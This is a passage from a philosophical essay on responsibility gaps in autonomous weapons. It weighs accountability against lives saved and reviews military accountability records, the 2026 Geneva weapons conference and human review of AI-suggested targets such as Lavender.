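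These replies are stronger if accountability matters as a way of expressing respect than if it is something people are owed. A man who owes his neighbour money can't settle the debt with flowers, even if flowers are a customary sign of respect. Similarly, if the army owes farmers an arrangement under which somebody will answer for their deaths, a minute's silence doesn't provide it. But Königs's comparison with a life still holds, because people sometimes have to leave a debt unpaid to save somebody, and they are usually right to do so.

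Champagne argues in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that Königs's position makes no sense. A hurricane can happen far out at sea without being a problem for anyone, but a calamity can't, because loss is part of what the word means. Champagne thinks "responsibility gap" works the same way, so anyone who admits that there are gaps has admitted that they are a problem. Königs anticipated this in a footnote, saying that on such a definition he would deny that gaps exist, which Champagne would count as progress.

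It wouldn't be much progress, because Königs could still describe a case in which a machine kills somebody and ask what is bad about nobody being to blame. Champagne also argues that if the ability to assign responsibility is good, the inability to assign it must be bad. But it is good that courts can convict murderers, and nothing is wrong when they can't convict anyone for a natural death. Königs and Sparrow disagree about whether a death at the automated checkpoint is more like a murder or a natural death.

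A loss of accountability can be worth accepting even if it is a real problem. Champagne compares an autonomous weapon to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that decide for themselves where to go. The film's hero throws the revolver away, and Champagne sees a case for doing the same with AI. But if the cowboys hit half as many bystanders as ordinary bullets do, a policeman who threw the revolver away would have to justify putting more bystanders at risk.

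### Preferring harms that somebody can put right

Linda Eggert, who described autonomous weapons as agents without duties, considers this choice directly. She finds that writers who disagree about responsibility gaps tend to share the assumption that whether we may let autonomous systems harm people depends partly on whether anyone can be held accountable. She calls this the Accountability Condition, and supports it by arguing that putting wrongs right has value in itself, so our ability to do it is worth protecting. She thinks a world where responsible people repair their own wrongs is in better moral order than one where the duty falls on whoever can afford it, though victims may still have a claim to compensation when there is no wrongdoer to pay it.

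An army that arranges for somebody to answer later might seem to be getting permission to kill now, much as sinners once paid for indulgences to avoid punishment. Eggert replies that the arrangement doesn't make any killing more permissible. She claims only that if two worlds contain the same wrongs, the one where people can put them right is better. The reply is convincing. It supports part of premise 4 by giving a reason against delegation when everything else is equal, but it doesn't show that anyone owes farmers the better world.

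Eggert is more worried about cases where machines would do much less harm than people. Someone who still wanted humans to decide would be preferring more harm, as long as somebody could be punished or held liable for it. She thinks this preference would be fetishistic and would use people as a means of keeping the moral accounts in order. She also thinks it would be confused, since wrongs matter only because people's rights do, and rights exist mainly to protect people from harm. She leaves open how much weight accountability should have, and suggests that it may vary from case to case.

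The charge of fetishism is unfair to some people who would accept extra deaths. A country that convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt lets some murderers go free, and a few of them kill again. Its citizens accept that risk because they think they owe defendants a high standard of proof. A defender of premise 5 can justify keeping an officer at the checkpoint in the same way. But the high standard of proof protects innocent defendants from punishment by the state. The officer is supposed to protect the farmers' claim to an answer, but keeping him there makes them more likely to be shot, so they might well decline the protection.

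### A hundred deaths or sixty

Suppose that in a year soldiers would kill 100 farmers by mistake and machines would kill 60, and that nobody could be held accountable for any of the 60. Let *w* be how bad it is that nobody can be held accountable for a death, as a fraction of how bad the death itself is. If *w* is 0.1, ten deaths for which nobody can be held accountable are as bad as eleven for which somebody can.

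If the possibility of an answer is what matters, and it exists for all 100 deaths that soldiers cause, then the soldiers' total is 100 and the machines' total is 60 + 60*w*. Machines are better when

60 + 60*w* < 100, which means *w* < 2/3.

Anyone who rejects these machines must therefore think that having nobody to hold accountable for a death is at least two-thirds as bad as the death itself. That would make giving three families someone to hold accountable at least as good as saving two lives, which few people would believe.

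When machines save fewer lives, a much smaller *w* is enough to favor the soldiers. If the machines would kill 95 farmers instead of 60, they are better only when *w* is below 5/95, or about 0.05. Someone who thinks having no one to answer for a death is a tenth as bad as the death itself should then prefer the soldiers.

The result also changes if what matters is whether anyone *actually* answers for a death. If soldiers answer for only 10 of their 100 killings, their total is 100 + 90*w*. The machines' total is still 60 + 60*w*, so they are better however large *w* is. They cause fewer deaths, and fewer deaths that no one answers for. The table shows some cases in between.

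| Killings that soldiers answer for | Soldiers' total | Machines are better when |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 100 | *w* is below 2/3 |
| 70 of 100 | 100 + 30*w* | *w* is below 4/3 |
| 50 of 100 | 100 + 50*w* | *w* is below 4 |
| 40 of 100 | 100 + 60*w* | always |

The table understates the case for the machines, because whoever chose to use them can still answer for that choice. If that were enough for half of the 60 families, even the first row would favour machines for values of *w* up to 4/3.

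### How often anyone answers

The figure of 10 in 100 is invented, but real armies don't seem to do much better. Pulitzer Center's *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (2024) describes a database that reporters built after repeatedly suing the American military for its records. It contains 781 possible war crimes in Iraq and Afghanistan that the military investigated. Investigators dismissed at least 65 per cent of them. They decided, for example, that soldiers had acted acceptably in shooting civilians who drove towards checkpoints too fast or without paying attention. In 151 cases, involving 572 alleged perpetrators, they found probable cause to believe that somebody had committed a crime or broken the rules on using force. The military convicted 130 of these people, and fewer than one in five of the 572 seem to have been sentenced to confinement. The median sentence was eight months.

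The database includes the abuse of prisoners and leaves out drone strikes. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war in the Middle East since 2014. None of the records it received includes a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. On 28 February 2026, an American missile strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were still trying to get the results of the investigation. In November, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined what accountability the laws of war require.

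Israel's record in Gaza is similar. Frankel and Magdy (2026), in *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab and Palestinian paramedics*, report that in August 2026, nearly three years into the war, the military announced its first criminal investigations into its troops' conduct there. It had reviewed 150 incidents and reached decisions on five. It opened criminal investigations into two and declined to open them into the other three, including an air strike that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers. After that strike, it had removed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three others.

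The research group Action on Armed Violence counted 52 cases, involving 1,303 deaths, that Israel said it had investigated or would investigate, Firstpost reports. One led to a conviction, for abusing detainees, and five to disciplinary action. The military closed seven without finding fault, and the other 39 were unresolved in mid-2025. Separately, 57 criminal investigations into deaths in custody had produced no indictment by July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Israeli military investigations into deaths in Gaza*. Lawfare reported that military lawyers reviewed some 360 incidents after the 2014 war in Gaza, and that the criminal investigations that followed had led to the conviction of three soldiers, all for looting.

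These figures count convictions and discipline, which is an imperfect measure of how often families get an answer. Some of the killings may have been lawful, or mistakes for which nobody deserved punishment, and some soldiers no doubt explained themselves to investigators. But an explanation in a confidential file doesn't reach the family, so the share of families who get an answer is probably small too.

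The victims of machines still lose something. A man who never pays his debts can't argue that his creditors would lose nothing if a court cancelled them. If an army could argue this way, its case for machines would get stronger the less it did about its soldiers' mistakes. But a human rights group can't make the army answer for those mistakes, so when it decides which policy to support, it has to consider how the army is likely to behave, and the bottom of the table may be the part that applies.

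A claim to hold someone accountable is worth something even if it is never met. Hind Rajab was five when Israeli troops fired on her family's car and killed them all. Her grandmother told Frankel and Magdy that the military's own investigation was not enough, and called for an international one. Even if she never gets it, people fired at that car, and she can keep demanding that they answer for it.

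### Weights, thresholds and bars

Sparrow's condition doesn't let us weigh the lack of anyone accountable against the number of deaths, as the arithmetic requires. It forbids a weapon if nobody can typically answer for the deaths it causes, however few there are. Under this condition, we would keep using soldiers who kill 100 farmers even if machines would kill only one.

One possible compromise is a threshold, such as forbidding delegation unless machines save at least 20 lives. In the example, this has almost the same effect as setting *w* at a quarter, which requires machines to bring 100 deaths below 80. But with other numbers, the two rules can give different results. With *w* at a quarter, machines always have to prevent more than a fifth of the deaths. A threshold of 20 lives permits a machine that reduces 1,000 deaths to 980, but forbids one on a road where soldiers kill 15 people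 a year, even if the machine would never kill anyone.

An army could also get around such a threshold. If machines would save five lives on each of ten roads, no single road would meet the threshold, but the ten together would if the army treated them as one project. A percentage threshold avoids this problem, but using one amounts to weighing lives saved against accountability.

### Choosing before anyone knows who will die

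We can test these rules by asking which one the farmers would choose. Suppose 100,000 people use the road each year, and each has a 10 in 10,000 chance of being killed with soldiers and 6 in 10,000 with machines. A farmer who doesn't know whether he will be killed might still choose the soldiers, because he wants somebody to have to answer for his death. People accept small risks for many reasons, as when they drive to a wedding. But if machines would kill only one person a year, an absolute ban on them would make his risk a hundred times greater than it had to be. Hardly anyone would accept that much extra risk just so that someone could be held accountable after his death.

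The test can't replace actual consent. A man who would have sold his car at a fair price can still complain if somebody takes it and leaves the money. Likewise, the fact that farmers would choose the machine may make it reasonable to use, but it doesn't release the army from a duty to them unless the army asks them and they agree.

Simpson and Müller reach a similar conclusion without adding up deaths. They want to answer Sparrow on his own terms, and he doesn't think a lower total is enough to justify a weapon. They argue that an autonomous weapon must pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and as little risk as technology allows.

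They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why the total isn't enough. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 of them will die. A government can choose between these policies, the third of which Simpson and Müller add:

- **Policy E** halves everyone's risk, and about 20 people die.
- **Policy F** cuts the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, and about 11 people die.
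- **Policy G** removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the other 10 million, and about 10 people die.

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of everyone else, and those million can reasonably object. Policy G is unequal too, but it makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like G. The army's own soldiers leave the road and face no risk, while the farmers face less than before. Similarly, a dam might burst and drown the villagers below it, but they are still better off if the river was more likely to drown them before it was built.

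If a weapon meets this standard, Simpson and Müller accept that it will sometimes kill civilians with no one to blame. They think the crucial question is whether the risk is fair, not whether somebody is responsible for each death. But they present their two conditions as necessary, not sufficient. A weapon could meet both and still deprive farmers of an answer, which could count against it.

### Machines change who dies

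Whether a weapon is more like policy G or policy F can depend on how we group the people it endangers. Say that 5,000 of the 100,000 people on the road carry irrigation pipe. Soldiers are equally likely to shoot any of the people on the road, so they kill 5 people with pipe and 95 without. The machine often mistakes pipe for rockets, and kills 50 people with pipe and 10 without. The machine reduces total deaths from 100 to 60, but raises the risk for people with pipe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

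Everyone on the road would have had reason to choose the machine before they knew who would need irrigation pipe, but a farmer with a truck full of it would not. If we apply Simpson and Müller's test to the pipe carriers separately, the machine is not allowed until engineers fix the fault. That result seems right, and weighing total deaths would not lead us to it.

Even if the machine lowers everyone's risk, it will kill different people. Eggert makes this point about self-driving cars, which will save people whom drunk or tired drivers would have killed, but will also kill some bystanders who would otherwise have been unharmed. Suppose the soldiers would have killed only 20 of the machines' 60 victims. The machines then save 80 people and kill 40 who would have lived.

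A change in the guard rota would also change who dies, so this isn't in itself an objection to machines. But the families of the 40 can say that a soldier would have let their relatives through. They can ask the commander why he chose the machine, and he can tell them that it made everyone on the road safer, including the people it killed. If he keeps the soldiers, the families of the 80 can ask him why he didn't use the machine. Under an absolute bar, he can only say that he wanted somebody to be able to explain the deaths to them, which is a much harder answer to give.

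### Choices for which nobody should have to answer

So far *w* has been positive, which assumes that a missing answer is always at least slightly bad. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome when every option fails somebody. A doctor who can save only one of two patients leaves an obligation unmet whichever she chooses, and she may regret it for the rest of her life.

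Danaher describes three ways people cope with such choices. They can pretend there is no conflict, hand the choice to somebody else, or accept responsibility for it. People who accept responsibility may be blamed for a decision that had no right answer. Handing the choice over moves the burden to others, such as the moderators who look at traumatic posts so that Facebook's users don't have to. A machine could make the choice without suffering. But Danaher thinks this brings relief only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the result, not even the people who handed the choice over.

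Danaher recommends this only for tragic choices and reliable machines, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the managers may be blameless for delegating, and that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

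Machines at the checkpoint would bring some of this relief, because no soldier would have to live with having killed an innocent man. This benefit should reduce *w* a little. But the question of whether the farmer was carrying pipe or rockets had a right answer, so the choice wasn't tragic in Danaher's sense.

His argument is also a better reason to spare people blame than to spare them from explaining their decisions. The doctor can tell a dead patient's family why she treated the other patient first, and they can accept that she did nothing wrong. Danaher suggests that an opaque machine may sometimes be better, because spelling out how it balances competing values would bring the burden back. The family would then lose the explanation as well as someone to blame, even though only the blame was unfair.

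### Keeping an officer and a machine

An army doesn't have to choose between soldiers alone and machines alone. The machine could pick out possible targets, and an officer could look at each one with enough time to look twice. Suppose that this arrangement would kill 65 farmers, five more than the machine alone, because the officer sometimes overrules it when it is right. If he can answer for all 65, the arrangement is better than the machine alone when

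65 < 60 + 60*w*, which means *w* > 1/12.

It is much easier to believe that a missing answer is a twelfth as bad as a death than two-thirds as bad. If the limit in premise 5 is a rule requiring such an officer, the premise is plausible where having a human decide leads to few extra deaths, even if the absolute bar is not.

But this calculation counts the possibility of an answer. If only actual answers matter, and the officers answer for one killing in ten, their total is 65 + 58.5*w*. That is better than the machine alone only if *w* is above 3 1/3, meaning that a missing answer is more than three times as bad as a death. An army that wants to justify the five extra deaths by pointing to accountability has to make its officers answer for far more than one killing in ten.

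## Weapons that select and attack people

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if the army made its officers answer for every killing, because they think death by machine is degrading whatever happens afterwards. Others object only because they think dignity requires someone who can answer for the killing. Campaigners often make both objections together, but they don't always apply to the same cases.

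Suppose a weapon finds an enemy gunner and kills him on its own. The officer who sent it had watched the hill for an hour, knew that only the gun crew was there, and will explain his decision to anyone entitled to ask. If death by machine is undignified in itself, the gunner has suffered an indignity even though somebody can answer for his death. Now suppose a masked soldier looks a farmer in the face, thinks about what the farmer's life is worth, and shoots him anyway. A human being made that decision, but the farmer's family will never get an answer, because the soldier's government has burned the unit's records and promised its troops immunity.

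### Death by algorithm

The philosopher Peter Asaro made an early case against these weapons in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argues that nobody may take a life without first considering whether the killing is justified in that case, and that a person can't pass this duty to an automatic process. He compares this duty with due process in court. A defendant can question whether a rule fits his circumstances before somebody able to understand the question, and he would lose that chance if software decided his case, even if its verdicts were accurate.

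An enemy soldier gets no hearing before anyone shoots at him, so the comparison with courts can't show that he is entitled to one. At most it shows that somebody should think about his case first. Asaro's argument therefore belongs mainly with the first objection, since it concerns what happens before the shot. But someone who has thought about a case can usually explain his thinking afterwards, so meeting Asaro's demand would often answer the second objection too.

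Christof Heyns, who served as the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, made both objections. His first was that an autonomous weapon reduces people to targets, data for a machine to process, and that a person facing one can't appeal to its humanity. A soldier, by contrast, might take pity on a frightened man. His second was that the right to life requires accountability.

The chance of mercy is worth having, though it is different from dignity. A soldier who can feel pity can also feel hatred, and a prisoner might be safer with a guard that felt neither. Many victims of human soldiers never had the chance to plead either, including the farmer driving up to the checkpoint at dusk, who was too far away for the soldier to see his face.

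Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument was about who could be held responsible. In *Robots and Respect* (2016) he turned to what it means to send a machine to kill someone. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, an attacker must treat the enemy as a person and direct hostility at him for reasons that concern him. Sparrow thinks that leaving the choice of victim to a machine may break this relation. He accepts that what an act expresses depends partly on shared understandings, but he doesn't think this makes the disrespect unreal. Spitting on a grave, for example, is a real insult even though it is one only because people take it that way.

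This argument applies even when someone is responsible for the attack. The officer in the gunner's case could answer every question about the attack and still have insulted the gunner. But the argument depends on people continuing to see killing by machine as insulting, which Simpson and Müller expect to change.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins offer an argument that depends less on custom. They describe a tacit contract between soldiers on opposing sides, in which each gives up his claim not to be attacked by the other and gains permission to attack in return. They argue that soldiers give up this claim only to other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they are taking. A soldier can't hand his permission to a machine, so whoever deploys one breaks the contract and wrongs the enemy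 soldiers it attacks.

This has the form that premise 1 requires, because the duty is owed to particular people and somebody breaches it. It would also answer the worry that nobody violated the victim's rights when everyone took care. But it covers only soldiers, and the farmer never agreed to let anyone shoot at him. It is also unclear why soldiers would have agreed to these terms. If machines spared more of the wounded and those trying to surrender, a soldier choosing in advance might well allow machines. Nobody wrote the contract down, so no text settles whether the contract allows them.

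### Bombs and mines

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks opponents of autonomous weapons overuse the word "dignity". In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), he argues that the word is reasonably clear when used for grave wrongs such as torture and severe humiliation, but loses its force when people apply it to anything they find repellent. He also asks what difference it makes to a missile's victims whether a pilot fired it.

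Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes these weapons, comes to a similar conclusion in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019). She thinks the weapons are contrary to dignity in several senses, but that other weapons are too. She advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, but also to cite the laws of war and the risk that such weapons will make wars more likely.

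These criticisms seriously weaken the first objection. Landmines and artillery shells can't recognise a human being or feel pity, and the gunner who fires a shell may be twenty kilometres from the people it kills. Anyone who thinks it undignified to be killed by a process that doesn't recognise one's humanity should object to much of modern warfare. Some people do, but their objection isn't specific to algorithms.

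The second objection is much less vulnerable to the charge of vagueness. If dignity includes the authority to demand an answer, we can tell fairly well when an army has disregarded it. Day-to-day policy could refer just to accountability, but we still need the word "dignity" to explain why the army owes an answer to the farmer's family and not only to its own lawyers.

Birnbacher's question about the missile also doesn't answer the second objection, since its defenders don't claim that the victim feels any different. A man whose business partner secretly cheats him has grounds for complaint, even though he feels no worse than he would if his partner were honest.

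The comparison with ordinary weapons is more troublesome. At the automated checkpoint, nobody can answer for the judgement that the farmer was a threat. But when gunners hit a farmhouse they didn't know was there, nobody judged the people inside to be a threat either. If the missing judgement wrongs the farmer, it seems to wrong the people in the farmhouse too.

A defender can reply that a shell doesn't select among people. An officer decided to bombard the hillside, and once he has explained why, and what he did to find out who lived there, there is no further decision to explain. The checkpoint weapon, however, treated the farmer differently from the driver in front of him. His widow may naturally ask "Why him?", and the best answer anyone can give her is what the software detected.

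That reply works, but it limits the cases the second objection covers. An army can use an autonomous weapon much as it uses artillery. If an officer sends one for twenty minutes over a stretch of open sea where there are only enemy warships, he has already made every judgement that matters and can answer for all of it. The same is true of the gunner on the hill. The second objection applies when a weapon has to tell people who may be attacked from people who may not, as on a road with farmers on it, and nobody checks its decision.

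### Soldiers who can't explain themselves

Both objections compare the machine with a human soldier, but Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, thinks this soldier is a fiction. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (*Harvard National Security Journal*, 2023), he argues that critics imagine somebody who sees accurately, reasons calmly, controls hatred and fear, and acts on his decisions. Heller cites decades of psychological research showing that real soldiers see what they expect to see and that fear and anger distort their judgement. He thinks machines may come to follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do.

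In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might, but the ship's computer had recorded it climbing.

If Heller is right about accuracy, his evidence strengthens the case for choosing fewer deaths over accountability. It does little to rebut someone who claims only that losing accountability matters to some extent. That person can agree that soldiers make terrible mistakes, since such mistakes are why soldiers need to be accountable.

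But the same psychology suggests a deeper objection, that soldiers can't give the answers the argument values. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. A soldier who tells the widow why he fired may likewise be making up a plausible story in good faith. The weapon's log might be a more accurate account of what caused the shot.

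This isn't decisive, because the widow wants more than an accurate account of causes. She also wants the soldier to say whether what he did was justified, and he can do that without knowing exactly what moved him. He can consider what he could see that evening and admit that it didn't justify shooting a man. If his account of his reasons turns out to be wrong, she can challenge it, and he can take it back and apologise, which a log can't do. Evidence like Heller's does show, though, that hearings should rely on recordings and other witnesses as well as the soldier's memory.

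### Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross

Human Rights Watch's 2014 report *Shaking the Foundations* treated objections based on the right to a remedy separately from those based on the principle of dignity. Its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*, published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, covered only accountability.

*Mind the Gap* considers whom a court might hold liable. A commander who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to massacre civilians would be guilty of a crime. Holding him liable is harder when the weapon does something he didn't intend. The law holds commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But a weapon can't commit a crime, because it has no criminal intent. Suing the manufacturer would also be hard, at least in the United States, where the law gives military contractors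 a good deal of protection.

The report gives a mix of reasons for caring about this gap: accountability deters future crimes, gives victims retribution, and lets society condemn what happened. None of these is quite the claim that somebody owes the farmer's widow an explanation. The gap the lawyers describe is also wider than the one in premise 3, because an officer who commits no crime when his weapon goes wrong can still explain why he used it.

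Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long an army may use them. The ban on unpredictable weapons fits the second objection well, because an officer can't properly answer for what he could not have foreseen. The ban on targeting people goes further than accountability requires, since it would protect the gunner on the hill. The ICRC supports it partly on ethical grounds, holding that it matters how people die in war and not only whether they do.

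### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Members add a protocol to the convention for each kind of weapon. A 1995 protocol, for instance, banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them.

In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva for its Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted the conference to order negotiations on a binding protocol. Members decide by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented such an order. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts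 are then to recommend whether it should be binding.

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, describes how the compromise came about. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued the talks informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning, after countries that wanted binding rules had softened their demands because they feared leaving without an agreement.

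A vote would have gone differently. In late October, a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, had called on the convention's members to move to negotiations. In that vote, 163 countries were in favour and nine abstained, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

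During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act. Afterwards, the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland, which chaired the meeting, called the outcome a significant step forward. That is partly right, because the experts previously had only to collect elements for a possible instrument, and now they have to write one. But they still work by consensus, so any country that opposed a binding treaty in November can block one in 2028.

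### Responsibility in the agreed text

The conference also endorsed the elements that the experts had adopted on 4 September. These include the principle that responsibility for using an autonomous weapon cannot pass to a machine. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows in more detail what the experts had in mind. (The initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems.) The draft's section on responsibility has three main parts:

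- States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain "at all times responsible and accountable" under international law for their decisions about these weapons.
- States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command.
- States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war, and to act on them.

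The draft also calls for training, interfaces that people can understand, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The word "dignity" doesn't appear in it. The closest provision requires the humans in command to give "due regard" to ethical considerations.

The final version differs from this draft. United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript, records Austria's delegate complaining that a few delegations forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The deletions included a paragraph telling states not to make or transfer weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, but the principle on responsibility remained. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Armenia's delegate had singled out human responsibility and accountability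 for praise the day before the experts adopted their report.

Governments that disagreed about almost everything else could agree on responsibility partly because the principle commits them to little. A rule that responsibility can't pass to a machine doesn't settle which person is responsible, or guarantee that anyone is. For the principle to work, an army has to arrange its operations so that some person knows and controls enough to answer for what happens. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomes the principle but insists that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Russia also says it favours human control, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

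The draft's idea of accountability is also closer to Bovens's than to Darwall's. Under the draft, an officer answers to his commanders and his state through internal mechanisms. Nothing in the section on responsibility requires anyone to tell the victim's family what happened, whereas the UN Human Rights Committee expects states to disclose the relevant details to the next of kin. If the experts want their instrument to respect the widow's standing, they could add a duty to report the findings of each investigation to the families of the dead. The addition would be short and wouldn't require agreement on a definition of dignity.

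The first objection has had less success in Geneva. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC complained that the experts agreed on neither of the bans it wanted and mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. Human Rights Watch thought the September text understated the progress of the discussions, but in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) it judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

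According to 日本時事新聞, the agreed description of an autonomous weapon excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing. This exclusion matters a great deal for software that recommends targets. It is sensible if people really make the decision, but if pressing a button counts as deciding, an army can take a system outside the rules by adding a person to press it.

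### Approval in twenty seconds

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* published a report by Yuval Abraham on a program called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man, and that he had "zero added-value as a human". The officers said the army knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

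In a 20-second check, an officer can catch only the mistakes he or she looks for. Suppose the software suggests 100 names and 10 are wrong, nine of them men and one a woman. An officer who checks only that each person is a man rejects the woman and approves the other 99, nine of them wrongly, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 9.

A 2025 Associated Press investigation, *As Israel Uses US-Made AI Models in War, Concerns Arise About Tech's Role in Who Lives and Who Dies*, shows what a better check involves. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters about two mistakes he had caught. In one, the software had mistranslated an intercepted conversation, because the Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher is also a word for a payment. The person who was supposed to check the translation missed the error at first. In the other, several people's files contained a spreadsheet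 titled "finals", and the system treated the people named in it as possible militants. It listed at least 1,000 school pupils who were taking exams. The officer said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence he saw in those files.

The military says its analysts examine the software's suggestions independently, together with senior officers. The officer's account is compatible with that, since he examined the evidence and found the mistakes. But he also said he came across the translation error by chance, and he worried that young officers under pressure to find targets quickly would jump to conclusions. His account is one man's testimony, and nobody outside the army can tell how many similar mistakes went unnoticed.

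Suppose another officer had approved one of the pupils as a target after 20 seconds, and the boy died in the strike. By Himmelreich's test, this officer controlled the outcome, because the boy would have lived if the officer had refused. The weapon wouldn't count as autonomous, because a person chose the specific target. Yet the officer had no grounds of his own for approving the strike. If the boy's mother asked why the army thought her son was a militant, he could tell her only that the software had suggested it.

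### What the officer must know and be able to refuse

To answer for the strike, the officer first needs to examine the evidence against this particular person himself. He has to be able to open the spreadsheet or listen to the call, and someone who understands the language has to be there to help. A score of 87 out of 100 isn't evidence he can judge, and neither is a summary written by the same software. Like a judge considering a blood test, he doesn't need to understand how the software works internally, but he should know how often it is wrong and what misleads it. If he knows that it confuses payments with grenade launchers, for example, he will listen to the call.

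He also needs to know what the strike will probably do, including who else is in the building. The boy's neighbours have claims against him too, and he can't answer them by saying he checked that the boy was a militant.

How long this takes depends on the evidence. Opening a file and seeing that it is an exam list might take two minutes, while a disputed identity might take days, so a rule that gave every target five minutes wouldn't ensure a proper check. The army should ask whether an officer in that position would usually notice a wrong suggestion. It can find out by slipping some false suggestions into his training, or into a copy of the live system that isn't connected to any weapon, and counting how many he rejects. If he approves nearly all of them, his approval is no evidence that a target is genuine, and he can't honestly give it to a family as a reason.

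Knowing all this is useless if he can't act on it. His refusal has to stop the strike, not just send the file to a less careful colleague. He has to be able to refuse because he is unsure, without having to prove the software wrong, since otherwise the burden of proof falls on the person targeted. He must also be able to refuse often without his superiors reprimanding him.

He should also write down his reasons before the strike, in a sentence or two such as "voice matches two earlier calls; seen carrying launcher on Tuesday; no one else in the house since noon". This protects the family against made-up explanations like those Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave, because he can't revise the note to fit what happened later. It also commits him to specific claims that could prove wrong. If the man on Tuesday was carrying irrigation pipe, the officer can admit that he misjudged what he saw, an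 answer nobody at the automated checkpoint could give.

Some decisions have to be made in seconds. A ship's crew can't spend two minutes deciding whether to shoot down a missile that will hit them in one. The officer has to think earlier, when he decides what the ship's defences may attack and in which waters, and he can answer for that decision if hardly anything innocent would fit the description. By contrast, men on a list of suspected militants who are at home with their families will usually still be there in an hour. Time is short in that case because of the number of targets the army wants to approve.

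An army that sets such a pace makes the officer a moral crumple zone, like the corporal with four seconds to press a button. The officer should still answer for approving a strike he knew he hadn't checked, because he could at least have objected. But the boy's mother is also entitled to question the commander who decided how many names each officer must get through in a day.

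## Hospitals, roads and insurance claims

Most people whose lives depend on an algorithm will never go near a battlefield. They may be waiting for a transplant, crossing a road or asking an insurer to pay for another month of nursing. Nobody is trying to kill them, so the objection to being hunted by a machine hardly applies. But they or their families may still want to know who is accountable if the algorithm gets it wrong.

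In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher John Tasioulas discusses people who apply for jobs for months without any human reading their applications. He finds this cold and possibly disrespectful even if the software chooses as well as an average recruiter, though he admits the worry is hard to state precisely. It becomes clearer when a decision concerns someone's life or liberty. If that decision is fully automated, the person affected has no decision-maker to ask for reasons or to hold accountable if the reasons are bad.

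Tasioulas thinks this loss matters more in some decisions than in others. Several sentences may be equally justified for the same crime, and a judge who picks a lenient one shows mercy, which he compares to giving a gift. He can see why people would keep human judges for reasons like this, even if sentences became somewhat less sound overall. In cancer diagnosis, he suggests, it may matter little or not at all whether a human is involved, and only accuracy matters.

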